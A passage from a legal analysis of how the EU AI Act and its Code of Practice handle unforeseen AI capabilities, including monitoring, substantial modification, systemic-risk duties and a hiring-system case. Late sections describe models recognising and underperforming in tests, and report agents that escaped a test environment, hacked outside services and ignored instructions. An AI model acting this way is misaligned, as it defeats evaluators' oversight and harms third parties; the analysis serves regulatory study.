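Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must check it against all the Act's requirements, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or sooner if a product law sets a shorter period. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

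The 2026 amendments moved some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office now has exclusive power over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The hiring company rents its model from an unrelated developer, so its national authority remains responsible.

Article 82 matters more for unforeseen abilities. It applies when a high-risk system complies with the Act and "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require measures that remove the risk, and the provider must apply them to every copy it has supplied in the EU. The Commission reviews whether the measures were justified.

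A provider ordered to act under Article 82 cannot defend itself by showing that it could not have foreseen the risk, because Article 82 applies even when the provider has complied with Article 9. It also cannot rely on Article 9(3), which limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. If no redesign or warning would make the hiring program safe enough, the authority could in principle require the company to stop selling it.

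Foreseeability does come up in one place, Article 79, which takes its definition of risk from the EU's market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020. That regulation, like the General Product Safety Regulation, refers to reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. But the authority assesses the risk after the problem has come to light, and a provider would struggle to call a use unforeseeable when its customers are already using the system that way.

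Whether a risk was foreseeable mainly affects whether the provider is responsible for having missed it. If the risk was not foreseeable, the provider did not breach Article 9 by missing it and should not be fined for that, but it still has to remove the risk.

### Updates and substantial modification

A provider that changes its product after release may have to assess it again. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider had not "foreseen or planned" it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with its current user. Although the hiring company assesses its own compliance, the new assessment matters because the company must look for risks again,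 using the knowledge and methods available by then.

Article 9 covers risks the provider could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it did, but the definition of substantial modification depends on what the provider actually included in its initial assessment. A provider can therefore avoid reassessments by describing many possible changes at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers.

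For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) limits how vague this description can be. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed them. For example, the hiring company might document that the program retrains itself every month on the past year's applications, and that no group's chance of reaching the shortlist may change by more than two percentage points. This would exempt ordinary shifts within that limit, but not a new ability to infer pregnancy. A sentence such as "the model may acquire new abilities" would hardly count as pre-determining that change.

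A newly discovered ability is not a substantial modification if nothing about the system has changed, because the definition requires "a change to an AI system". The same applies when a user finds a better way to phrase a request. Adding tools or scaffolding does change the system, and Schnurr lists both among the changes that can affect its risks.

The definition of substantial modification is harder to apply when the change happens in a neighbouring system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from different providers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, as planned in its documentation. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its provider tested it with, and it may miss patients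 who are getting worse. Nobody has substantially modified either system, yet patients face a new risk. Article 72 covers this better than the rules on modification do, because it requires the alarm system's provider to monitor such interactions.

Suppose the developer of the hiring company's model replaces it overnight without telling anyone, and the program can now infer illness. The company did nothing, but its program has still changed, because the model is part of the program and the definition does not specify who has to make the change. The exception for learning systems does not apply, since the model was replaced and did not adapt itself.

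The company might still have planned for the update. Its first assessment might state that the developer replaces the model about twice a year and describe the tests the company will run each time. The company would then have foreseen the replacement but not the new ability. On the wording of Article 3(23), this could be enough to keep the update from being a substantial modification, because the provider has to foresee the change and the text does not mention its effects. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, which Schnurr summarises, suggests the opposite. It treats a change as substantial if the change takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or increases the risk, and requires new protective measures. The guide's approach seems better, since otherwise a provider could exempt every future model by stating in its first assessment that the model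 will be replaced.

Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which the vendor of a hiring system swaps the model itself, and leaves the answer open. He worries that a strict approach would discourage companies from improving their products. As a compromise, he suggests checking from time to time whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. If the model's developer offers fixed versions, the hiring company can take the simpler precaution of staying on one version until it has tested the next.

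### Customers and suppliers

Article 25 can make someone else the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens to a deployer or another company that:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

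Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a program for ranking applicants and then reconfigures it to judge existing staff for promotion. The retailer gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer would probably become the provider and take on all the provider's duties, including those in Article 9. Reasonable foreseeability would then depend on what a company in the retailer's position should know about the altered program.

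The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes sharing technical documentation and "known limitations and failure modes", and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that the new provider does not seem to have a direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification, so the original provider may never learn that a customer's changes have exposed a dangerous ability.

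The rules work less well for AI agents. An employer might buy an agent as a general office assistant, and it might start ranking job applicants as part of a larger task without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case because the new purpose results from the agent's behaviour, not from a decision. A silent model update causes a different problem. Read literally, Article 25 could make the model's developer the provider of the hiring program, because the developer is a third party whose update substantially modified the program. A court would probably avoid that result if the developer did not know the program existed.

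A company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and other help it will give. The amendments added AI models by name to the list of supplies this duty covers. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The Act does not specify what these agreements must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers could tell providers which risks they have identified, what they have done about them and how widely they tested. After release, suppliers could pass on news of updates and of incidents in other products that use the same component. News of incidents would be especially valuable for unforeseen abilities. If an insurer's chatbot turned out to infer illnesses from customers' messages,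 the developer could warn the hiring company, whose product uses the same component, before any employer noticed a pattern. Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to help investigate an incident, so the provider must rely on the agreement for that help.

Schnurr would apply these duties only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. This is practical, because a provider can hardly sign an agreement with every website its agent visits. But it also means that information from further up the chain reaches the provider only if each company passes it on. (Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its content.)

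### Whether monitoring closes the gap

Schuett argued in 2022 that monitoring widens the range of risks a provider must deal with without harming legal certainty. This argument has merit because a provider that only has to respond to evidence does not have to guess about unknown abilities, and the evidence can reveal risks that no reasonable test before release would have found. Under Schuett's definition, once a discovery is public, the risk also counts as known for companies with similar products. Authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

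The point about legal certainty applies more to fines than to continued sales. A provider can know at launch that it will not be punished for missing an unforeseeable risk, but it can't be sure it will be able to keep selling the product, because Article 82 allows an authority to demand changes to a system that complies with every rule.

Time is a more serious problem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 30% of applicants normally reach the shortlist, but the program reduces this to 24% for people with chronic illnesses. A standard statistical test would need results for about 440 chronically ill applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, about 26 of them would have lost a place on a shortlist. An employer with 20 such applicants a month would need 22 months to collect that many results. A provider that pooled results from 50 such employers would need about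 two weeks.

The provider can therefore detect the problem much sooner than any single employer, but only if it knows which applicants are ill. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* allows providers to process health data to detect bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, but they may not give others access to it. Employers may run such checks under the same conditions, though the provision does not require them to. An employer could presumably send the provider totals that identify nobody. The provider could also keep testing the program with invented pairs of CVs that differ only in a gap or a phrase, which uses no health data and harms no applicants.

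Some harm happens too quickly for these duties to prevent it. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, agents took harmful actions against outsiders within single runs of an exercise. A reporting deadline of 15 days, or even two, is too late to protect the first victim of such an action. Correction can also come too late. A provider can switch off software on its own servers within minutes, but by then the employer has already hired someone else. Copies that customers run on their own computers may stay in use even after a recall.

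Other abilities, such as inferring illness without changing the ranking, leave no trace in the data. Monitoring also misses abilities that nobody has used yet. If the program could help someone break into computers, the first sign in the data might be a successful attack. Providers can find such abilities only by continuing to test after release. Article 72 permits data from "other sources", which could include such tests, but it does not clearly require them.

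Finally, someone other than the provider often holds the evidence. Employers see whom they interview and how their managers actually use the program. Article 26 requires them to monitor it, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. But an employer that reports discrimination may expose itself to claims. The model's developer may have records of every request the program sends, but Schnurr points out that the hiring company typically cannot see the developer's logs. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data with providers, although the systems they use can do some of the most serious harm.

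A provider could also choose to learn as little as possible, since its duty to investigate a risk starts only when it "becomes aware" of the risk. The duty to monitor actively is meant to prevent this, and a provider that collected no useful data would breach Article 72. A breach would be harder to prove if the provider collected plenty of data on accuracy but none on health. To show that the monitoring plan was inadequate, an authority would have to argue that the provider should have thought of health. It would have faced the same argument over the tests before release.

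## The separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The hiring company can monitor its own program, but most of what it knows about the language model inside it comes from the model's developer. If the model is among the most capable on the market, the Act gives the developer a duty to look for risks, separate from Article 9. Developers have had this duty since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, so there is already some experience of applying it to undiscovered abilities.

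### Classifying a model by its training compute

Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models ("high-impact capabilities") or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute, with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

A developer can work out whether it will cross the threshold while it is still planning. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need:

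6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate their training compute before the main training run and allow an error of up to 30%. A developer that can "reasonably foresee" crossing the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. The developer only has to foresee how much compute it will use, which is far easier than foreseeing what the model will be able to do.

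The legislators explained this choice in *Recital 111*, which the European Commission reproduces on its website. They called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and conceded that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". Duties that began only once someone had established what a model could do would often begin too late, so the threshold triggers the duties before the developer investigates the capabilities.

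Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Developers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data. If they use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, they need not count the compute that went into the parent. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and stay below the threshold. The count also excludes the computation a model uses while it works, although UK AISI's tests showed how much more a model can do when given more of it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and may consider its autonomy and the tools it can access, but only after someone has noticed its capabilities.

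A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission then expects benchmark results, either achieved or forecast from scaling analyses, so predictions of capability can count as evidence. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue in the meantime. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control.

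### What the developer has to foresee

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the four duties that Article 55 gives these developers. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks" at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

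The words "reasonably foreseeable" appear in the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), but not in Article 55. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale to the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

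The definition of systemic risk applies the foreseeability test to effects, not to capabilities. A developer that knows what cheap, skilled hacking would do to society has therefore foreseen the effect, whether or not it expected its own model to have the skill. A developer could still argue that it could not foresee the effects of an ability it did not foresee, and so had no systemic risk to assess, but the definition supports this argument less than Article 9 does. Effects that have already happened count without any foreseeability test, and so does impact that comes from a model's reach.

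The developer in the hiring case might have to consider the risk that its model infers illness from a CV. One unfair recruitment product is hardly a systemic risk, but if hundreds of products use the same model, the same inference could disadvantage ill applicants across the EU. When enforcement began, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The developer's best counterargument would be that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. If a small, cheap model can infer illness from a CV just as well, the definition of systemic risk probably does not cover that inference, even if it harms many applicants.

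### How the Code of Practice handles unknown abilities

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page publishes the Code with a list of signatories that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Developers that do not sign have to show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

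The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers for two main documents. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general. The Model Report explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable, and the developer gives it to the AI Office by the time of release. The developer must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other systemic risks.

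For each of the four risks, the developer divides capabilities into measurable tiers, at least one of which its model has not reached. Under Measure 1.1, it must then estimate when it "reasonably" foresees having a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must state the assumptions behind it. For example, a developer might estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next cyber tier by mid-2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

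Forecasts of this kind are often wrong, especially for single abilities. They still have legal value because they exist before anything goes wrong, so an authority can check the reasoning against what people knew at the time. This reduces the hindsight problem that any dispute over Article 9 will have. But a developer can make its forecast range so wide that no outcome would contradict it, and the Code requires no forecast for an ability that nobody has assigned to a tier.

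Measure 3.2 partly fills that gap by requiring evaluations to include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Article 9 has no requirement this explicit, because its testing rules rely on metrics defined in advance. Under the Code, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods, and testers should have access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. In most cases, independent evaluators must also test the model.

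This testing is still somewhat limited because, under the Code, its purpose is to improve understanding of a risk that the developer has already identified. Testers looking into cyberattacks may find an unexpected way to break into a network, but they have no particular reason to test how the model handles CVs.

Measure 4.1 calls for developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and safeguards being circumvented. Suppose a developer sets a risk tier at 50% success on a set of attack tasks, and its model scores 30%. Other people using better tools found that the developer's earlier tests scored 8 points too low, and the developer expects planned updates to add 15 points. The adjusted score is 53%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

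This is close to the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, though gains may not simply add up as they do in the example. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, but it mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a factor to consider, which gives developers a reason to check how far their past tests fell short.

Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before going any further if the risks are unacceptable, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. It may have to delay the release, restrict access or withdraw the model. Article 9 has no equally clear rule for a risk that is acceptable today but probably won't be in six months.

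Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the developer's safety argument would stop holding. For example, a developer who argues that a model is safe because it cannot plan an attack from start to finish would have to add that better scaffolding or ten times the token budget may change this. The developer must identify what its conclusion depends on, but does not have to predict the ability itself. This requirement is realistic because the effects of tools, scaffolding and token budgets are well documented.

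Measure 7.6 lists reasons to update the report. They include:

- one of those conditions has come about;
- the model has had further training, new tools or more computation for each task;
- companies have begun to use it in materially different products;
- it or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- testers have developed materially better methods.

The last two are particularly useful for unknown abilities because neither requires a change to the model. Under the rules for high-risk systems, a newly discovered ability is not a substantial modification if the system has stayed the same. Under the Code, a better testing method or an accident involving a competitor's similar model can be enough to require the developer to reassess its own model. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.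 It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code's precautionary recital supports these measures. It applies particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and it calls for developers to extrapolate from current research and adoption trends when they identify risks. This fits reasonably well with the antibiotics judgments, since a documented trend is a kind of evidence. But a recital to a voluntary code is weak authority, and it mainly helps to interpret the measures.

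| Question | High-risk systems | Most capable models under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider forecast new abilities? | Not expressly | Yes, for each risk with capability tiers |
| Must it test without a fixed measure? | Not expressly | Yes, for each identified risk |
| What is the "state of the art"? | Generally accepted good practice, in the draft standard | The forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice |
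| Does a better test method require a new assessment? | Only through the regular review | Yes, if it is materially better |

One exemption weakens the scheme by letting developers skip parts of it, including independent evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, and the developer must not reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario. But two models with equal scores can solve different tasks, as the research on scaffolds showed. The exemption is therefore sensible for a slightly cheaper version of an old model but riskier for a model with a new design, where equal scores are weak evidence of what else has changed.

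### Elicitation in the Code and in published reports

All of this depends on testers bringing out what a model can do, so Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and scaffolding, and adjusting how much computation it uses.

The tests must also reflect how two groups outside the company could use the model. The first is anyone who might misuse it in the scenario under assessment. If a criminal group could use 100 million tokens per attack, a test that uses one million is inadequate. The second is ordinary customers. The developer must test the model with the tools and scaffolding it is likely to have in their products, including those that companies already use with similar models, unless it can exclude such use. A recital limits this duty to "reasonably foreseeable"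 integrations, but a developer can hardly call a type of scaffold unforeseeable once it is in common use.

Outsiders can compare this standard with what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this comparison for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. According to one entry, testers varied the token limits in cyber evaluations and reported "pass@5" results on some questions about dangerous weapons. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

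A determined user may make far more than five attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, five independent attempts have only about a 14% chance of producing a success, compared with 95% for a hundred. A five-attempt test can therefore meet the field's usual standard and still miss an important ability.

The comparison is limited evidence of compliance because it covers only what developers reported, and they may have run tests they did not describe. Only four of the eight developers had signed the Safety and Security chapter. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were on the market before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, which suggests that a model released before August 2025 could gain new abilities in 2026 and still have the 2027 deadline.

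Developers can't easily claim they did not know what following the Code involved. In November 2025 the testing organisation METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which it based mainly on the Code and wrote from the point of view of an imaginary developer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the Code's Safety and Security chapter could be a guide to global expectations for the most advanced models. If it becomes one, courts may also consult it when deciding what a large company should have foreseen under Article 9. The Code was not written for small sellers of hiring software and would be a harsh standard for them.

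### Models that recognise tests

Elicitation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere, an assumption that is increasingly doubtful. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason why newer Claude models did better in their scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute reported further evidence in December 2026 that models recognise tests.

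A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates the problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of the scenarios, the testers will measure a rate of 1%:

0.20 × 5% = 1%

If the next version treats 95% of the scenarios as likely tests, the measured rate falls to 0.25%, even though the model is no safer in ordinary use. Someone who sees only the two rates might conclude that the developer has solved most of the problem.

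Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Some models misbehave even when they recognise the test, and a model may behave well in a test for the same reasons it behaves well elsewhere. Recognising a test is also likely to affect results more for tendencies than for capabilities. If testers suspect that a model is hiding a skill, they can fine-tune it on the task and see whether the skill appears. They would find it much harder to use fine-tuning to learn how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real.

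The Code covers part of this problem. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms, and Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that minimise the risk of this. Developers must also show that their results apply outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. These rules will not make a test indistinguishable from real use, so for the most advanced models, a clean result before release is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago. Monitoring after release therefore matters more.

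A developer that knows its model often recognises when it is being tested has a specific reason to doubt good test results. It therefore cannot later rely on those results alone to show that the model's misbehaviour was unforeseeable.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these duties itself, through the AI Office. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when these powers took effect. With so few staff, the unit will probably rely heavily on what developers report for now.

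The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that requests went to more than 30 companies, mostly those not already in informal contact with the Office.

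Then several incidents became public. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over an outside website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when the report had arrived. A few days later, researchers described an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not filed a formal report on the attack, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

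The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. That clearly covers someone stealing the model. It less clearly covers the model attacking someone else, unless the attack also causes one of the harms in the Act's general definition, such as serious damage to property. The Code is wider because it covers serious breaches to which a developer's model has led. It gives the developer five days to report them, but does not define "serious" either.

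In October the Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises it. The questions concerned an OpenAI agent that had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organisations. They covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

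*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible reason is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If an agent escapes during an internal test of an unreleased model, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

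The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run and expect the developer to assess systemic risks from then on. The Code likewise requires evaluations during development. On this view, an incident in the laboratory is part of the model's history, and a developer that released the model without taking the incident into account would have assessed the risks badly. This reasoning does not cover models that the developer never releases. The gap matters because developers may keep some of the most capable models for their own use.

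None of these steps has settled what a developer ought to have foreseen. The record so far is mainly requests and warnings, including a spokesman's reminder that the Commission can recall models "in extreme cases". But the AI Office can ask each company for the forecasts, margins and failure conditions it wrote down before the incident and compare them with what happened.

### What reaches companies that build on a model

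The hiring company would benefit greatly from seeing that material, but it has no general right to it. Article 53(1)(b) entitles it only to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, detailed enough for the company to meet its own duties. Signatories to the Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) commit to keeping this documentation up to date and passing on the relevant parts.

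The Commission's list of what the documentation should contain is rather basic. It includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture, its types of input and output, how to integrate it, and where its training data came from. Evaluation results belong to a separate set of documents, which the developer gives the AI Office on request. Under the Code, the developer also sends the Office the full Model Report, and publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

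As a result, the hiring company may learn that the model accepts text and images without learning that testers once saw it guess people's health. The general duty to explain capabilities and limitations is broad enough to cover such a finding, and a developer that knew its customers sold hiring software would have little excuse for leaving it out. But the list does not specifically mention it, and a developer that tests mainly for weapons and cyberattacks may have no such finding to report.

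If the developer's documentation mentions that the model infers personal characteristics from text, the hiring company cannot call the resulting risk unforeseeable under Article 9. An omission gives the company only a limited excuse, because the documentation describes the model in general and the company knows the model will be reading CVs. If the company thinks the developer has broken its duties, it can complain to the AI Office, which now has a channel for such complaints.

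### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The hiring company could also change the model by fine-tuning it on past recruitment decisions. The Act does not specify when the company would then take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would do so only if the fine-tuning changed the model significantly. The rough threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

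If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the applicable limit with such a model must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

The Commission had first considered a much lower threshold. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft guidelines would have made a company the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than about 3 × 10^21 operations. The table applies both thresholds to a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. Two of the percentages are Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the share of the original training compute needed to teach a model to use tools (0.1%) and to train it on a larger model's explanations (2.5%).

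| Change made by another company | Training compute | Above the draft line? | Above the final line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 0.1% of the original compute | 3 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning with 2.5% | 7.5 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Further training with 40% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| New tools or scaffolding, without training | 0 | No | No |

There is a good practical case for the higher threshold. A company can calculate before it starts whether its compute will exceed it, just as a developer can with the 10^25 threshold. A low threshold would have made many ordinary businesses providers of general-purpose models. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's compute also treats companies alike whether they adapt large or small models, because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model.

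The Commission also considers that the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, so the company that makes the modification should assess it. This implies that the developer can and should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Code supports this reading, since it requires developers to use fine-tuning when they test a model and to make their safeguards robust against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. On this view, responsibility for modifications below the threshold stays with the original developer, which knows the model best and has the money to test it.

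Compute is a poor guide to how surprising a modification's effects will be, which weakens the argument. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour in many unrelated areas by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens and the original training used 10 trillion tokens, a single pass through the examples would take about 0.00003% of the original training compute. The threshold would be more than a million times higher. Specialists had not expected the effect, so it is hard to argue that a developer can foresee what every small modification will do.

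The developer may not know that someone has modified its model. If anyone can download the model, thousands of companies can fine-tune it on data the developer never sees. The developer can test some likely kinds of fine-tuning, but the company that chooses the data is in a much better position to notice what went wrong. That company has to manage the risks under Article 9 if it sells a high-risk system, but it may have no duty under the Act to assess the new ability if it sells a general assistant that is not high-risk.

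The guidelines' one-third threshold is only indicative, however, and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission could therefore treat a company as the provider if fine-tuning that used little compute had given a model a dangerous new capability, though this would surprise companies that had relied on the threshold. The guidelines also note that when a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may matter who controls the model's weights (its parameters). If the developer keeps control of them, the modification may count as the developer's own, and the developer would then have to include it in its risk assessment.

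A fairer rule might keep the one-third threshold for the full set of duties and add a small duty below it. Anyone who fine-tunes a model with systemic risk and supplies it to others could have to run a short set of standard safety tests and send worrying results to the original developer, who could act on them. The tests would cost little compared with a full assessment. At present, neither the Act nor the Code requires this testing and reporting from companies below the threshold.

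## Three cases tested against the duty

The three cases in this section are hypothetical. In each, a provider assesses its system in 2028, when Article 9 applies to all three kinds of system, and harm later results from something the provider did not expect. Whether Article 9 covers the systems depends partly on the European Commission's draft classification guidelines. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, so the examples in the final guidelines may differ.

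The same questions apply to each case, in this order. Does Article 9 cover the system and the risk? Was the risk reasonably foreseeable? Could design have reduced it? Did a duty arise only after release, and who bore that duty? The four readings of "reasonably foreseeable" use different tests, which are whether investigation could detect the risk, whether an informed average risk manager would think of it, whether looking for it is worth the cost, and whether the state of the art would reveal it.

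### Case 1: a hiring system moves to a larger model

A company sells software that ranks job applicants. In June 2028 it assesses an update that replaces the software's small language model with a larger one. The company already removes names and photographs from CVs and knows the old model treated men and women about equally. The CVs do not mention health or ethnicity, but the larger model infers both from neutral wording and ranks ill applicants and ethnic minorities lower. An employer notices in November, after several hundred of these applicants have missed out on interviews.

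Article 9 covers the system. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists ranking tools as high-risk even if recruiters can override them, but a tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database can be exempt. Article 9 also covers the risk, under point (a), because employers are using the software as intended.

By June 2028, the published evidence that models can infer personal traits goes back more than four years. *Beyond Memorization* (October 2023) was the first comprehensive study of the subject. The models read real Reddit profiles and guessed attributes such as location, income and sex. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. Using models cost about a hundredth as much as using people for the same work and took about a 240th of the time.

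Inferring a trait does harm mainly when the model acts on it, and models apparently do. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of a user's race, gender and age consistently influenced the models' answers. For example, the models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants.

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), language models identified people's ethnicity from names in Florida and North Carolina voter files with up to 84.7% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method. The hiring company removes names, but *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even simple classifiers could often identify traits such as gender and country of origin from Reddit comments better than a naive guess. The company therefore had little reason to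 assume that its small model, let alone the larger one, couldn't infer such traits from text without names.

The main results of these studies concern traits such as ethnicity and sex, so the company could argue that nobody had warned it about illness. However, the Commission's page on employment says that a ranking tool could lead to the exclusion of "candidates with disabilities". The harm was therefore already documented, even if this particular way of causing it was not.

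The company could have reduced the risk through the design of its hiring software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system in which one stage extracts information from the CV and a later stage scores it. The company could pass only skills and qualifications to the scoring stage, so that the larger model never sees the applicant's own wording. This is a better option than anonymising the text, because *Beyond Memorization* found that neither anonymisation nor the models' own safety training protected people's privacy against these inferences. The company could also keep the old model until it has compared outcomes for the groups at risk.

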